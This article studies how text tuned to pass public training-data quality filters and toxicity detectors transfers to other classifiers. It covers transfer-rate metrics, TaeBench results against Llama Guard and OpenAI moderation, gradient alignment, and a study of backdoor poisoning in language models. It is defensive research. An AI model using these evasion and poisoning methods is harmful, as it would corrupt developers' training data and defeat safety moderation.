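# Transfer of adversarial documents between differently trained text classifiers

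## Text classifiers as filters for training data

Developers of large language models take much of their training text from the web, and they commonly use a text classifier, called a filter, to decide which documents to keep. The filter gives each document a score, which determines whether the document enters the training corpus. Several filters are public, so anyone can download the weights and score their own pages. Someone can therefore keep editing a web page until it passes a public filter, even if the page has no value as training text. Such a page is an adversarial document. If it also passes a second filter that was not used during the editing, the edits have transferred. How often this happens matters most to developers who train their own filter and keep it private, because a private filter protects them only to the extent that it rejects documents tuned to pass other filters.

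### Why developers filter web text

Open training corpora mostly start from Common Crawl, a free archive of website snapshots collected since 2007 that now holds petabytes of data. Much of it is menus, boilerplate and gibberish. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that training on such text can harm a model. It adds that filtering too aggressively leaves too little text to train on, because pretraining usually goes through the data only once or a few times.

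A team at Hugging Face cleaned Common Crawl with hand-written rules and removed duplicates, which left 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then ran a classifier for educational value over the result and kept 1.3 trillion. They trained otherwise identical models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. The classifier's selection raised the score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) describes the gain as a saving in training data, with 38 billion filtered tokens doing about as well as 350 billion unfiltered ones.

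Commercial developers also filter this way. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM among the models whose developers used a classifier to select web text.

### From a document to a decision

Once every document has a score, the developer sets a threshold. With a fixed threshold, the developer keeps every document that scores at or above a set value. With a percentile threshold, the developer ranks the crawl by score and keeps a top share, such as the top tenth, so the score a document needs depends on the other documents in the crawl. An outsider who knows a fixed threshold can work out in advance whether a document will be kept, but must estimate a percentile threshold from a large sample of similar pages.

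Most public quality filters follow one of two designs. The cheaper uses fastText, a library from Facebook's research group. In training, fastText learns a vector (a list of numbers) for every word and often for every pair of adjacent words. To score a document it averages the vectors of all the words and pairs in it and hands the average to a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the products. Since both steps are linear, the result is the same as if each word or pair carried a fixed number of points, c, and the classifier averaged the points:

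score = σ(b + (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n)

Here n is the number of words and pairs, b is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A word gets the same points wherever it appears. Word order affects the score only through the pairs, and longer context has no effect. In return, the classifier is fast. In *FineWeb-Edu FastText classifier*, kenhktsui reports a speed of more than 2,000 documents a second on a CPU.

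The other design starts from a small transformer that someone else has already pretrained on a large body of text. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and it processes each word together with the words around it. The pretrained transformer is the filter's backbone, and the developer trains a small extra layer on top of it to turn its output into a score. The training examples are pages rated by a much larger language model, the annotator model. Running the annotator model over trillions of tokens would cost far too much, so it rates a few hundred thousand pages and the small model learns to imitate the ratings. Even with the small model, Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors to score their 15 trillion tokens.

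The extra computation may produce better training data. *Fasttext vs BERT* describes an experiment comparing a fastText filter with one built on BERT (an early small transformer from Google). Both filters were trained on the same examples and applied to the same web pages, and models of 1.4 billion parameters were then trained on the pages each filter kept. The models trained on the top 20% of pages by BERT score generally did best.

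### Three public filters

For the FineWeb-Edu filter, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 random pages from a single 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. The model scored each page from 0 to 5, adding to the total as it worked through a list of criteria. To keep it from favouring highly technical pages such as paper abstracts, the team told it to look for knowledge at grade-school and middle-school level. They trained a linear regression on top of Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, whose weights they left frozen, using 410,000 of the ratings and keeping 50,000 for validation. They round the output to a whole number and keep pages that score at least 3, so a raw output of 2.5 is enough. Of the thresholds they tried, 3 gave the best compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other tests such as HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the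 sensible continuation of a passage.

Hugging Face reports an F1 score of 82% for its *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, a small model trained to imitate Llama's ratings, with those ratings taken as the truth. (F1 combines the share of kept pages that deserved to be kept with the share of deserving pages that the filter kept.) The model card has a table of results on 46,867 held-out pages. Llama rated 4,339 of those pages 3 or higher, and the filter kept 2,679 of them, or 62%. It also kept 834 pages that Llama had rated below 3, close to a quarter of everything it kept. F1 for the kept pages alone is about 68%. The published 82% looks like an average over kept and dropped pages, and dropped pages are more numerous and easier to classify. Most of the wrongly kept pages were just below the threshold, since Llama had rated 764 of them 2 and the other 70 1. The filter kept none of the 5,694 pages that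 Llama rated 0. So it is wrong fairly often even when no one is trying to fool it, though seldom by much. Hugging Face also warns on the card that the filter may rely too heavily on academic-looking content when it gives high scores.

DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project on selecting training data, filters documents with a fastText classifier trained to tell reference texts from random Common Crawl pages. The filter uses no page ratings. The reference texts are OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people answer questions in plain language. The classifier scores each document by how likely it is to belong with the reference texts, and the developers keep those that score above a percentile threshold. According to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters each remove around 90%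 of the data.

Nait Saada and colleagues worked out what a DCLM-style score measures. If a document has probability r among the reference texts and w among ordinary web pages, an ideal classifier gives it the score r / (r + w), which rises with the ratio of r to w. A document therefore ranks high if it is likely among the reference texts and unlikely on the open web, and its accuracy affects the score only indirectly. The team also filtered web text with several reference sets and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on school science questions. For most reference sets, however, filtering past a certain point made the models worse at predicting the reference texts themselves, even though the filter is meant to find similar text. The researchers argue that the filter helps mainly by removing noise, and that the "quality" it scores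 is close to similarity of style or subject.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC combines both designs. Su and colleagues took the same pages that Hugging Face had used and had two other models rate them: Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B-Instruct and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. They trained one filter on each set of ratings, with the FineWeb-Edu backbone and training settings, and added DCLM's fastText filter as a third. They left out the FineWeb-Edu filter itself for licensing reasons, because its labels came from Llama 3. Each filter sorts the crawl into 20 grades of about 5% each, and a document's final grade is the highest of its three, so it needs the top grade from only one filter to be ranked at the top.

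They then measured the value of each of the 20 grades by continuing the training of a partly trained model on it. Instead of setting a single cutoff, they merged the grades into five levels that a developer can mix in chosen proportions. The combination marked 25% of the text as high quality, against 8% to 14% for single filters, with test results as good or slightly better. This gain is possible because public filters overlap so little. Of the pages that either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM rates high, only about a tenth are rated high by both. The new filters are also public. The card for NVIDIA's *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier* lists a raw threshold of 2.5, in effect the same as FineWeb-Edu's, and an input limit of 512 tokens, a few hundred words.

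### How toxicity filters get their labels

A toxicity filter instead estimates how abusive a text is and keeps only documents that score below a threshold. Its training labels often come from people. Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on online abuse, released two widely used collections. One has about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowdworkers labeled for toxicity, obscenity, threats and insults. The other has close to two million comments from news sites, each labeled with the share of raters who found it toxic. It also records which comments mention an identity such as a religion or sexual orientation, because earlier classifiers had learned to treat the mere mention of certain groups as abuse.

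ToxiGen contains roughly 274,000 short statements about 13 minority groups, some hateful and some harmless, written by the language model GPT-3. Most labels are based on the kind of prompt that produced the statement, and human raters checked only part of the dataset. Almost none of the hateful statements contain slurs or swearing, so a classifier that relies on individual words has trouble detecting them. NVIDIA lists ToxiGen and both Jigsaw collections among the training data for a classifier that sorts web pages by type of text. All three consist of comments or single statements, which are much shorter than the documents a training-data filter has to score, and this difference in length causes errors even without an adversary.

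### Adversarial documents

An adversarial document is one that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, without changing the content that should determine the label. The surrogate is the classifier the author tuned the document against, typically a public filter. The target is a different classifier, not used in the tuning, on which the author or an experimenter then tests the document.

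The condition about content is the hardest part of this definition to apply. Suppose a quality filter would drop a page of empty product promotion. Its author might change a few words until the score clears the threshold. A reader would hardly notice the difference, and the page is still empty, because the edit only exploits an accident in how one classifier weighs words. The author might instead rewrite the whole page in the style of a textbook while keeping the same empty claims. This exploits a real correlation, since web pages written like textbooks do tend to have educational value, and so restyled documents may carry over to other filters more readily than small edits. Or the author might replace the promotion with a clear, correct account of how the product works. In that case the filter is right to keep the page, whatever the author's motives.

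Style and substance are not always easy to separate. Su and colleagues tried to improve low-quality pages by having a language model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. Models trained on a mix that included the rewrites gained 1.5 points on average across ten tests, but they did not check whether the rewrites kept the facts right. Anyone who reports that a document fooled a filter therefore has to say what stayed the same in the document while its score went up.

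### A filter against poisoned text

Filters stop some hostile text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) tests a way for a dataset's owner to detect that someone else has trained a language model on it. The team planted poisoned documents that teach the model a secret response to a secret prompt, although the secret itself appears nowhere in the training data. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough, and it did not hurt the models' benchmark results. A public NVIDIA classifier rated every poisoned document low quality.

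The classifier in that test, NVIDIA's *Quality Classifier DeBERTa*, was trained on 22,828 Common Crawl samples that annotators had marked as high, medium or low quality, considering accuracy, clarity, grammar and usefulness. NVIDIA gives its accuracy as 83%, but measured this on samples that were also in the training set, which probably overstates it. Even on these samples, the classifier labelled as medium 402 of the 1,479 (27%) that the annotators had all called low. It nevertheless caught all the poisoned documents, most likely because they were so conspicuous. They read as strings of unrelated words and word fragments because Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to make them look natural, and the team acknowledges that further work could make such documents stealthier. The test is good evidence that an off-the-shelf filter blocks an attacker who ignores filters, but it did not include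 an attacker who had downloaded the same classifier and tuned the documents against it.

A developer who worries about that second attacker can train its own filter without much difficulty. NVIDIA's documentation for its data-curation toolkit describes three steps: sample good and bad text, train a fastText classifier on it, and score the corpus. But a home-made filter may still have much in common with the public ones. Su and colleagues reused Hugging Face's pages, backbone and training settings for their own filters and changed only the annotator model. The question is whether a document tuned to pass one public filter also passes a filter that differs in random seed, architecture or the labels it learned from, and how much safety a developer gains from each difference.

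## How transfer between classifiers is measured

To measure transfer, an experimenter tunes a batch of documents against the surrogate, keeps the ones that fool it, and runs those through the target. The transfer rate is the share that also fool the target. Researchers differ over which documents to count in the denominator, and on the same data that choice can change the rate from 2% to 95%.

### The transfer rate as a conditional probability

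Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, give a definition that works for any pair of classifiers, although they test it on images. Applied to filters, with D for a document that deserves rejection and D′ for its tuned version, it becomes:

transfer rate = P(target keeps D′ | surrogate keeps D′, and both filters rejected D)

The vertical bar means "given that", and the conditions to its right determine which documents count in the denominator. The denominator excludes documents for which tuning failed on the surrogate. It also excludes those whose originals the target accepted, because the target was already wrong about them before the changes. Swapping the surrogate and target usually gives a different rate.

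Many studies do not require the target to have classified the original document correctly, so its ordinary mistakes count as transfers. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes this measure, the fooling rate, as the most popular. If P examples fool the surrogate and Q of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is Q / P.

*TRS* (2021), which is about training groups of image classifiers that resist transfer, uses a joint probability instead. It is the chance, over all inputs, that both classifiers judge the original correctly and both misjudge the altered version. In terms of filters it splits into three factors:

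joint probability = P(both reject D) × P(surrogate keeps D′ | both reject D) × transfer rate

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues object that the first factor depends on how accurate the two classifiers are and the second on how well the attack works against the surrogate. If a weaker attack fools the surrogate half as often, the joint probability halves, even if the documents that do fool it are as likely as before to fool the target.

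A fourth measure is the drop in the target's accuracy. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) takes 245 altered texts from each of two datasets and subtracts the target's accuracy on them from its accuracy on the originals. Texts that the target misclassifies in both versions don't affect the difference. However, an alteration sometimes corrects a mistake by accident, and each correction offsets one text that did fool the target.

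These measures can diverge widely, as an experiment on toxicity classifiers shows. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) altered texts until classifiers built on BERT or its successor RoBERTa misjudged them, then gave the altered texts to Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. They count a transfer when Llama Guard was right about the original and wrong about the altered version. They do not say whether they divide by all the altered texts or only by those whose originals Llama Guard got right, but their numbers suggest the second. Llama Guard recognised only about 6.5% of the original toxic Jigsaw comments, so a transfer rate calculated over all toxic comments could hardly exceed 6.5%, but the reported rate for toxic comments altered to fool BERT is 26.3%.

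Of 1,000 toxic comments, Llama Guard flagged roughly 65 in their original form and missed about 17 of those after they were edited. The conditional rate is 17 out of 65, or 26%. As a share of all 1,000 comments, it is under 2%. The fooling rate is about 95%, because it also counts the 935 comments that Llama Guard had missed before editing (assuming that no edit caused it to flag one of them).

A transfer rate can combine two kinds of error: toxic text classified as harmless, and harmless text classified as toxic. For the Jigsaw comments, the combined rate was only 3.1%, but just 583 of the 7,400 comments that the researchers set out to alter were toxic. The rate therefore mostly measures how often Llama Guard wrongly flagged harmless comments after they were edited. Someone trying to get bad documents into a training corpus cares only about the first kind of error.

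### The base transfer rate

Some classifiers are easier to fool than others, regardless of which model a document was tuned against. To account for this, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured a base transfer rate for each target. They trained the target twice with the same settings but different random seeds, tuned texts against one copy and tested them on the other. They then compared this rate with the rate for texts tuned against a different kind of model.

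A made-up case shows why raw transfer rates can mislead. Model A has a base transfer rate of 90% and model B has one of 60%. Texts tuned against a third model, C, fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. The raw rate is higher for A, but it is 20 points below A's base rate, while B's is only 10 points below its base rate. C's texts fool A more often mostly because A is easier to fool in general. The differences between C and B reduced the attacker's success less than the differences between C and A did.

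A developer can use the same numbers to estimate how much each change to a private filter helps. If the filter differs from the public one only in its seed, the developer can expect tuned documents to transfer at the base rate. With B's base rate of 60%, a new seed alone stops 40% of the tuned documents, and a more thorough change that lowers the rate to 50% stops another 10%. A study that reports only the 50% makes the whole reduction seem due to the thorough change. The base rate can be well under 100%; in the team's own news experiments, fewer than half of the texts transferred even between models of the same architecture family.

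For each surrogate, the team attacked 1,000 test texts, picked 500 of the successful attacks at random, and counted how many the target misclassified. They did not check whether the target had classified the original texts correctly, so the count includes its ordinary mistakes. Subtracting the base rate removes part of this error because the target makes many of the same mistakes in both tests. With 500 texts and a rate near 40%, the sampling error in a single figure is about 4 percentage points in either direction. Smaller gaps mean little unless one averages them over many pairs of models, as Yuan and colleagues did.

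Subtracting the transfer rate from the base rate can mislead when base rates differ a lot. A fall from 90% to 70% is 20 points but less than a quarter of the attacker's successes, while a fall from 30% to 15% is only 15 points but half of them. It is safer to report both rates so that readers can compare them by difference or by ratio. The base rate is also not a strict upper limit, because texts tuned against several models at once sometimes exceed it.

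### Separating the tuning from the rewriting

The base transfer rate compares one surrogate with another. It cannot show whether a document passed the target because of the tuning or because of the rewriting itself. Any rewrite may fix grammar, cut clutter or add length, and a document just below the threshold may then pass by chance. The control is a neutral rewrite, a new version of the same document made by the same method but without feedback from a classifier.

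An invented example shows the arithmetic. A public and a private filter both reject the same 1,000 documents. After tuning against the public filter, 800 of them pass it, and 200 of those 800 also pass the private filter. The transfer rate is 200 out of 800, or 25%. (The joint version, out of all 1,000, is 20%.)

The experimenter then makes neutral rewrites of the same 800 documents and finds that 60 of them (7.5%) pass the private filter, so the tuning accounts for 17.5 of the 25 percentage points. The rewrites have to come from those 800 documents rather than all 1,000 because the 200 that resisted tuning were probably further from the threshold, and including them would make the control's pass rate too low.

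Suppose the experimenter mistakenly includes another 150 documents that the private filter had accepted from the start. The public filter rejected them before tuning and accepts them afterward, and the private filter still accepts them. The apparent transfer rate is now 350 out of 950, or about 37%, although the private filter is no easier to fool than before. A developer may still want this figure, because it is the share of documents that would end up in the developer's corpus, out of all those that pass the public filter after tuning. But the 150 extra documents would have got in without any attack, and only a better filter would keep them out.

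Published studies of transfer seldom include neutral rewrites. Yuan and colleagues, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga, compare tuned texts with their originals or with texts tuned against another model. This omission matters less for small edits, because changing two words at random rarely changes a page's classification. For fully rewritten documents, a transfer rate measured without neutral rewrites as a control is weak evidence about the effect of tuning.

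### A higher score and a crossed threshold

All these rates count threshold crossings and don't measure how far the score moved. Suppose a private filter keeps documents that score at least 0.5. Tuning raises one page's score from 0.20 to 0.45 and another's from 0.48 to 0.51. Only the second page counts as a transfer, though its score rose by 0.03 and the first page's rose by 0.25.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines transferability as the target classifier's loss on the altered input, where loss measures how wrong the classifier is. In the paper's experiments, the loss is −y·f(x), where f(x) is the classifier's raw score and y is the correct label, +1 or −1. For a page that a filter should reject, y is −1, so the loss is f(D′), the target's score for the altered page D′. Subtracting f(D), its score for the original page, gives the gain from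 the edit.

A document enters the developer's corpus if its score crosses the threshold, but an experimenter should still report the scores themselves, because thresholds change. If the developer moves from keeping the top 10% of a crawl to keeping the top 20%, an adversarial page that was previously rejected may get in, and the transfer rate goes up even though no document or classifier has changed. With the scores, a reader can calculate the transfer rate for any threshold.

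Scores from two filters are rarely on the same scale. FineWeb-Edu's run from 0 to 5 and a fastText filter's from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.3 on one is not comparable to a gain of 0.3 on the other. Converting each score into a rank within the same sample of web pages makes the filters easier to compare, as does setting their thresholds so that they are equally strict. Demontis and colleagues matched thresholds for detectors of Android malware. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate apps and then compared how much altered malware got past. Quality filters can be matched in the same way by having both keep the same share of one crawl.

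The measured transfer rate also depends on the surrogate's score. An attacker can stop as soon as a document crosses the public threshold or keep going until the score is far above it. Demontis and colleagues chose to keep going because earlier work had found that inputs the surrogate misjudges with high confidence transfer more often. Two studies of the same pair of filters can therefore report different transfer rates just because one stopped tuning earlier.

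### Altered texts that are no longer toxic

If an edit removes the insult from an abusive comment, the comment is no longer toxic, and a detector that lets it through is correct. Counting that result as a transfer inflates the transfer rate.

For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 automatic attack methods against three surrogate toxicity classifiers of their own, two built on DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) and one on a BERT model for abusive language. The attacks altered Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw and a set of offensive tweets, producing 936,742 texts that the surrogates classified as harmless. Some edits swapped one insult for another. Others removed the insult altogether, which made the text useless as an adversarial example. One such edit turned a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running a city into a remark about "capable geeks".

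The team kept 264,672 of the texts, or 28%. Most of the loss came from removing exact duplicates, which left 475,248, rather than from checking validity. Checks for grammar and natural wording left 401,782. In the last step, a text stayed only if both a prompted language model (Mistral 7B) and a classifier trained on human labels called it toxic. People also rated a random sample of 200 texts at each stage. They found 88.5% of the raw texts toxic and 94.2% of the final set. The rest, about 11.5% and 5.8%, had been counted as successful attacks without having fooled a classifier. With samples this small, the improvement is only about twice its standard error.

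The last step removed 34% of the remaining texts, although human raters had found only 12% of them harmless. If the samples are representative, it removed about 104,000 toxic texts along with 33,000 harmless ones. The two judges are themselves classifiers, and the toxic texts they removed had fooled at least one of them, so those texts are probably the most likely to fool other detectors too. Checking validity with a classifier may therefore lower the measured transfer rate, while skipping the check raises it. Having people read the texts avoids both errors but costs much more.

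### Results on detectors that took no part in the tuning

Zhu and colleagues then ran the test portion of the final set through four detectors that they had not used to make it: detoxify, an open-source classifier; OpenAI's moderation service; the first version of Llama Guard; and NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit run here with GPT-3.5. Their success rate is the share of altered texts that a detector misses, whether or not it caught the originals. For three of the detectors, they also report the share of unaltered toxic texts missed, which partly substitutes for a control.

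| Detector | Wikipedia comments, unaltered | Wikipedia comments, altered | Tweets, unaltered | Tweets, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails | not given | 8.9% | not given | 7.3% |

Llama Guard missed 77% of the altered Wikipedia comments, the highest rate in the table, but it also missed 44% of the unaltered ones. The increase of 33 points is not far from detoxify's 27. OpenAI's service missed 22% of the altered comments, slightly less than its rate on the unaltered ones, so there is no sign that the attack transferred to it on that dataset, although the 22% alone might suggest that it did.

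The table's columns are based on different sets of texts. The attacks could only start from comments that a surrogate had flagged, which were probably easier for other detectors too, and the last filtering step removed texts that had fooled its judges. Both would tend to make the increases in the table too small. One comment could also yield many altered versions, but this would not tend to have the same effect. The paper gives no base transfer rate, but it comes close by reporting that a DistilBERT classifier trained on Jigsaw comments, like two of the surrogates, missed 75% of the altered Wikipedia comments.

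NeMo Guardrails looks by far the most robust, partly because it is strict. The researchers also altered harmless texts until their own surrogates called them toxic, and NeMo Guardrails flagged 60% of the ones based on Wikipedia comments, while Llama Guard flagged 3.5%. Training on adversarial texts can also make a classifier flag more harmless ones. When the team added altered toxic texts to the DistilBERT classifier's training data, it missed 15% of the toxic test texts instead of 75%, but the share of altered harmless texts it flagged rose from 56% to 75%. Adding a balanced number of altered harmless texts as well lowered that share to 53%, and the classifier missed 16% of the toxic texts. A filter that rejects almost everything has a transfer rate near zero, so a low rate is good only if the filter still keeps the documents it should.

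## Why the same text can fool two classifiers

Edits that raise a document's score on one filter will also raise its score on a second filter that was not used in the tuning, if the two filters respond to changes in a text in similar ways. Filters respond similarly largely because they learned from similar data. A short calculation gives the size of the effect.

### Following one filter's gradient on another

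The calculation comes from Demontis and colleagues. They assume that the attacker knows what kind of input the target classifier takes, but does not know its weights or training data and cannot submit inputs to it. Someone who tunes a page against a public filter and hopes to pass a private one is in much the same position.

Suppose a filter reads a document as a list of numbers x, such as how often each word occurs. The gradient g of the filter's score lists how fast the score rises as each number in x increases. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length, ‖g‖, is the rate of rise in that direction. The surrogate's gradient is gₛ and the target's is gₜ.

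An edit adds a change δ to x. If the change is small, or the target is close to linear, the target's score rises by about

δ · gₜ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The attacker cannot see gₜ. Working with the surrogate alone, the attacker gets the largest rise from a change of size ε by moving along the surrogate's gradient:

δ = ε gₛ / ‖gₛ‖

Substituting this into the first expression gives ε (gₛ · gₜ) / ‖gₛ‖. Since gₛ · gₜ equals ‖gₛ‖ ‖gₜ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients, the surrogate's gradient length cancels out:

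rise in the target's score ≈ ε × ‖gₜ‖ × cos θ

An attacker who could tune against the target itself would have θ = 0 and a gain of ε‖gₜ‖. With a surrogate, the attacker gets only a fraction cos θ of that gain.

The formula also helps explain why documents that barely pass the surrogate often fail on the target. Suppose the two filters have gradients of equal length and a page starts equally far below both thresholds. If the attacker stops as soon as the page reaches the surrogate's threshold, the page has covered only a fraction cos θ of the distance to the target's threshold. With a cosine of 0.8, the page is a fifth short, and the change would have to be 1.25 times as large to get it through. With a cosine of 0.5, it would have to be twice as large, and with a cosine of zero, tuning against the surrogate doesn't help.

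### What makes transfer stronger or weaker

Demontis and colleagues draw three factors from this analysis: the target's own vulnerability, the alignment of the gradients and the complexity of the surrogate.

The target's vulnerability is the length of its gradient. A filter whose score changes sharply when a page changes slightly is easier to push over its threshold, whichever surrogate the attacker used. Comparing raw gradient lengths between filters can mislead because filters score on different scales. It is more useful to compare each gradient's length relative to how far a page's score must rise to cross the threshold. Demontis and colleagues give a similar warning and compare gradient lengths only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

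Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between two filters' input gradients. Because it depends on both filters, a public filter may be a good surrogate for one private filter and a poor one for another.

The surrogate's complexity does not appear in the formula, which treats the score as a straight slope. It matters because real attacks take many steps. A complex model fits its training data closely, and its score tends to have many small peaks and dips. A search that climbs such a score can stop at a peak that no other model has. To measure this, the researchers imagine training the surrogate on many samples from the same source and compute the variance of its loss (here, its score) at a given input:

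V = average of (loss²) − (average of loss)²

If V is large, the best edit against the surrogate depends on the sample the surrogate was trained on, so it is less likely to work against other classifiers.

They first tested this on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each learning algorithm, they trained a complex model and a simpler, more strongly regularised one. Regularisation penalises large weights or otherwise limits how closely a model can fit its training data. The two versions had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but the simpler one had smaller gradients and was harder to fool when attacked directly. It was also the better surrogate on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. As the formula predicts, the closer two models' gradients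 were, the larger the share of a direct attack's damage that the transferred attack achieved.

The main findings held in a second experiment, on detectors of Android malware. These detectors read 5,000 yes/no features of an app, such as whether it requests a certain permission. Such features are closer to text, because a word is also either present or absent. The attacker could only add features, up to 30 per app.

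These results suggest that a simpler private filter should be harder to fool, but a simple public filter is more useful to an attacker, and the developer of the private filter doesn't control the public one. A linear filter isn't necessarily simple in this sense. A fastText filter has no local maxima where an attacker's search could get stuck, but it learns separate weights for a great many word pairs, and the weight for a rare pair depends heavily on which pages were in the training sample.

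### A ten-word document and two linear filters

The effect is easy to see in a fastText filter without the constant b, the word pairs and the final function σ. A document's score is then the mean of its words' points, and the filter keeps documents whose mean is at least 0. The calculation above is exact for this filter as long as the document's length stays the same. The gradient is the list of points divided by the number of words, so two filters are aligned to the extent that they give similar points to the same words.

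In the invented example below, the public and private filters each give a ten-word document a total score of −2.0, or a mean of −0.20 per word. An attacker looks at the public filter and replaces words A, B and C with near-synonyms A′, B′ and C′.

| Words | Public filter, before → after | Gain | Private filter, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → A′ | −0.5 → +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.4 → +0.1 | +0.5 |
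| B → B′ | −0.4 → +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.2 → +0.3 | +0.5 |
| C → C′ | −0.3 → +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 → −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Seven other words | −0.8 → −0.8 | 0 | −1.3 → −1.3 | 0 |
| Total | −2.0 → +0.4 | +2.4 | −2.0 → −1.2 | +0.8 |
| Mean | −0.20 → +0.04 | +0.24 | −0.20 → −0.12 | +0.08 |

The document passes the public filter but fails the private one. Two of the three replacements help on the private filter, though less than on the public one, and the third hurts. This counts as a failed transfer, even though the document's score on the private filter went up.

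The private filter's gain is smaller than the public filter's for two reasons. Their lists of gains for these words are only broadly similar, with a cosine of 0.75. The private filter also reacts less to the same words, so its list has a norm of 0.73 against 1.41, a ratio of 0.52. The formula multiplies the cosine by this ratio, which would give the private filter 39% of the public filter's gain. The actual share is a third, because the formula assumes that the attacker can change each word in proportion to its gain, but a word can only be replaced whole.

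The attacker needs another 1.2 points to get through the private filter. The first three replacements added about 0.27 points each on average, so at that rate the attacker would need five more, changing eight of the ten words in total. The result could hardly pass as the same document. If the private filter had scored the original document −0.07 instead of −0.20, the same three replacements would have raised the score to +0.01 and the edits would have transferred. Edits to a document just below the private threshold can therefore transfer even when the two filters agree very little. Each word counts for less in a longer document, so the effect depends on the share of words the attacker changes.

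### Shared correlations in the training data

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine near zero. If two independently trained classifiers have clearly aligned gradients, the alignment must have a cause, and the obvious candidate is their training data. A classifier learns which words go with which label, so two classifiers that see the same associations will score words similarly.

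Yuan and colleagues tested how well associations between words and labels can fool classifiers on their own. They built two sets of rules for replacing words with synonyms and applied both to AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, and to short movie reviews labelled positive or negative. One set came from an ensemble of six trained classifiers and ranked replacements by how much they changed the ensemble's scores on the training texts. The other used no classifier and ranked replacements by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Both sets could change at most 30% of the words in a text, and the researchers applied them without querying the classifiers under attack.

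| Share of attacks that succeeded | News, word statistics | News, ensemble | Reviews, word statistics | Reviews, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 classifiers | 39.6% | 69.0% | 79.0% | 87.7% |
| BERT | 19.7% | 33.0% | 45.1% | 58.3% |

On movie reviews, rules based on word counts in the training data succeeded nine-tenths as often as rules from an ensemble of six trained models, but on news they succeeded only a little over half as often. A large part of what these classifiers have in common is therefore visible in the training data, and the rest presumably comes from how trained models use context. On news, the ensemble's rules did about as well as an attack that queried each target roughly 176 times per text and succeeded 69.1% of the time. BERT was harder to fool with either word counts or the ensemble's rules. The ensemble's figures for all 63 classifiers are slightly inflated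 because the 63 include the six that produced the rules.

Some of these associations are clearly accidental. In the movie reviews, "toilet" is strongly associated with negative reviews and not at all with positive ones, while "bathroom" shows the opposite pattern, even though reviewers mean the same thing by both words. Most likely each word occurs only a few times. A classifier trained on those reviews cannot distinguish such accidents from meaningful associations, so its score will often change when one word replaces the other.

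Yuan and colleagues also tested how much individual words mattered to different models by removing words one at a time from a headline about the computer company HP. Most of the models relied mainly on the same three words, "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while the BERT-type and character-based models spread their reliance over more words. When the researchers tried synonyms for "Storage", "depot" had the strongest effect on most models. This is a rough check of gradient alignment in text classifiers, although it covers only one sentence.

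All 63 classifiers learned from the same training texts, however, so they shared the chance associations in that sample as well as any that hold in news or reviews generally. A private filter trained on freshly sampled pages would share only the general ones. Chance associations should matter most for rare words, because a few hundred thousand training pages are enough to estimate how common words relate to the label. The results for word statistics therefore probably overstate how well such edits would transfer to a filter trained on different data. They are a better guide for filters that reuse a public set of pages, as NVIDIA's did. Filters that share an annotator model also share its biases.

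Accidental patterns in shared training data cannot fully explain transfer. In the digit experiment of Demontis and colleagues, attacks transferred even though the surrogate and the target had no training images in common.

### Fragile patterns that are really there

A well-known explanation for this transfer comes from research on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that classifiers learn patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. Models trained on different samples of the same kind of data learn the same patterns, so an attack on those patterns works on all of them.

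They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, its usefulness is the average of y·f(x) over the data, and a feature is useful if this is above zero. To find out whether it is also robust, let an adversary change each input within a permitted range and take the worst case:

robust usefulness = average of the smallest y·f(x + δ) over all permitted changes δ

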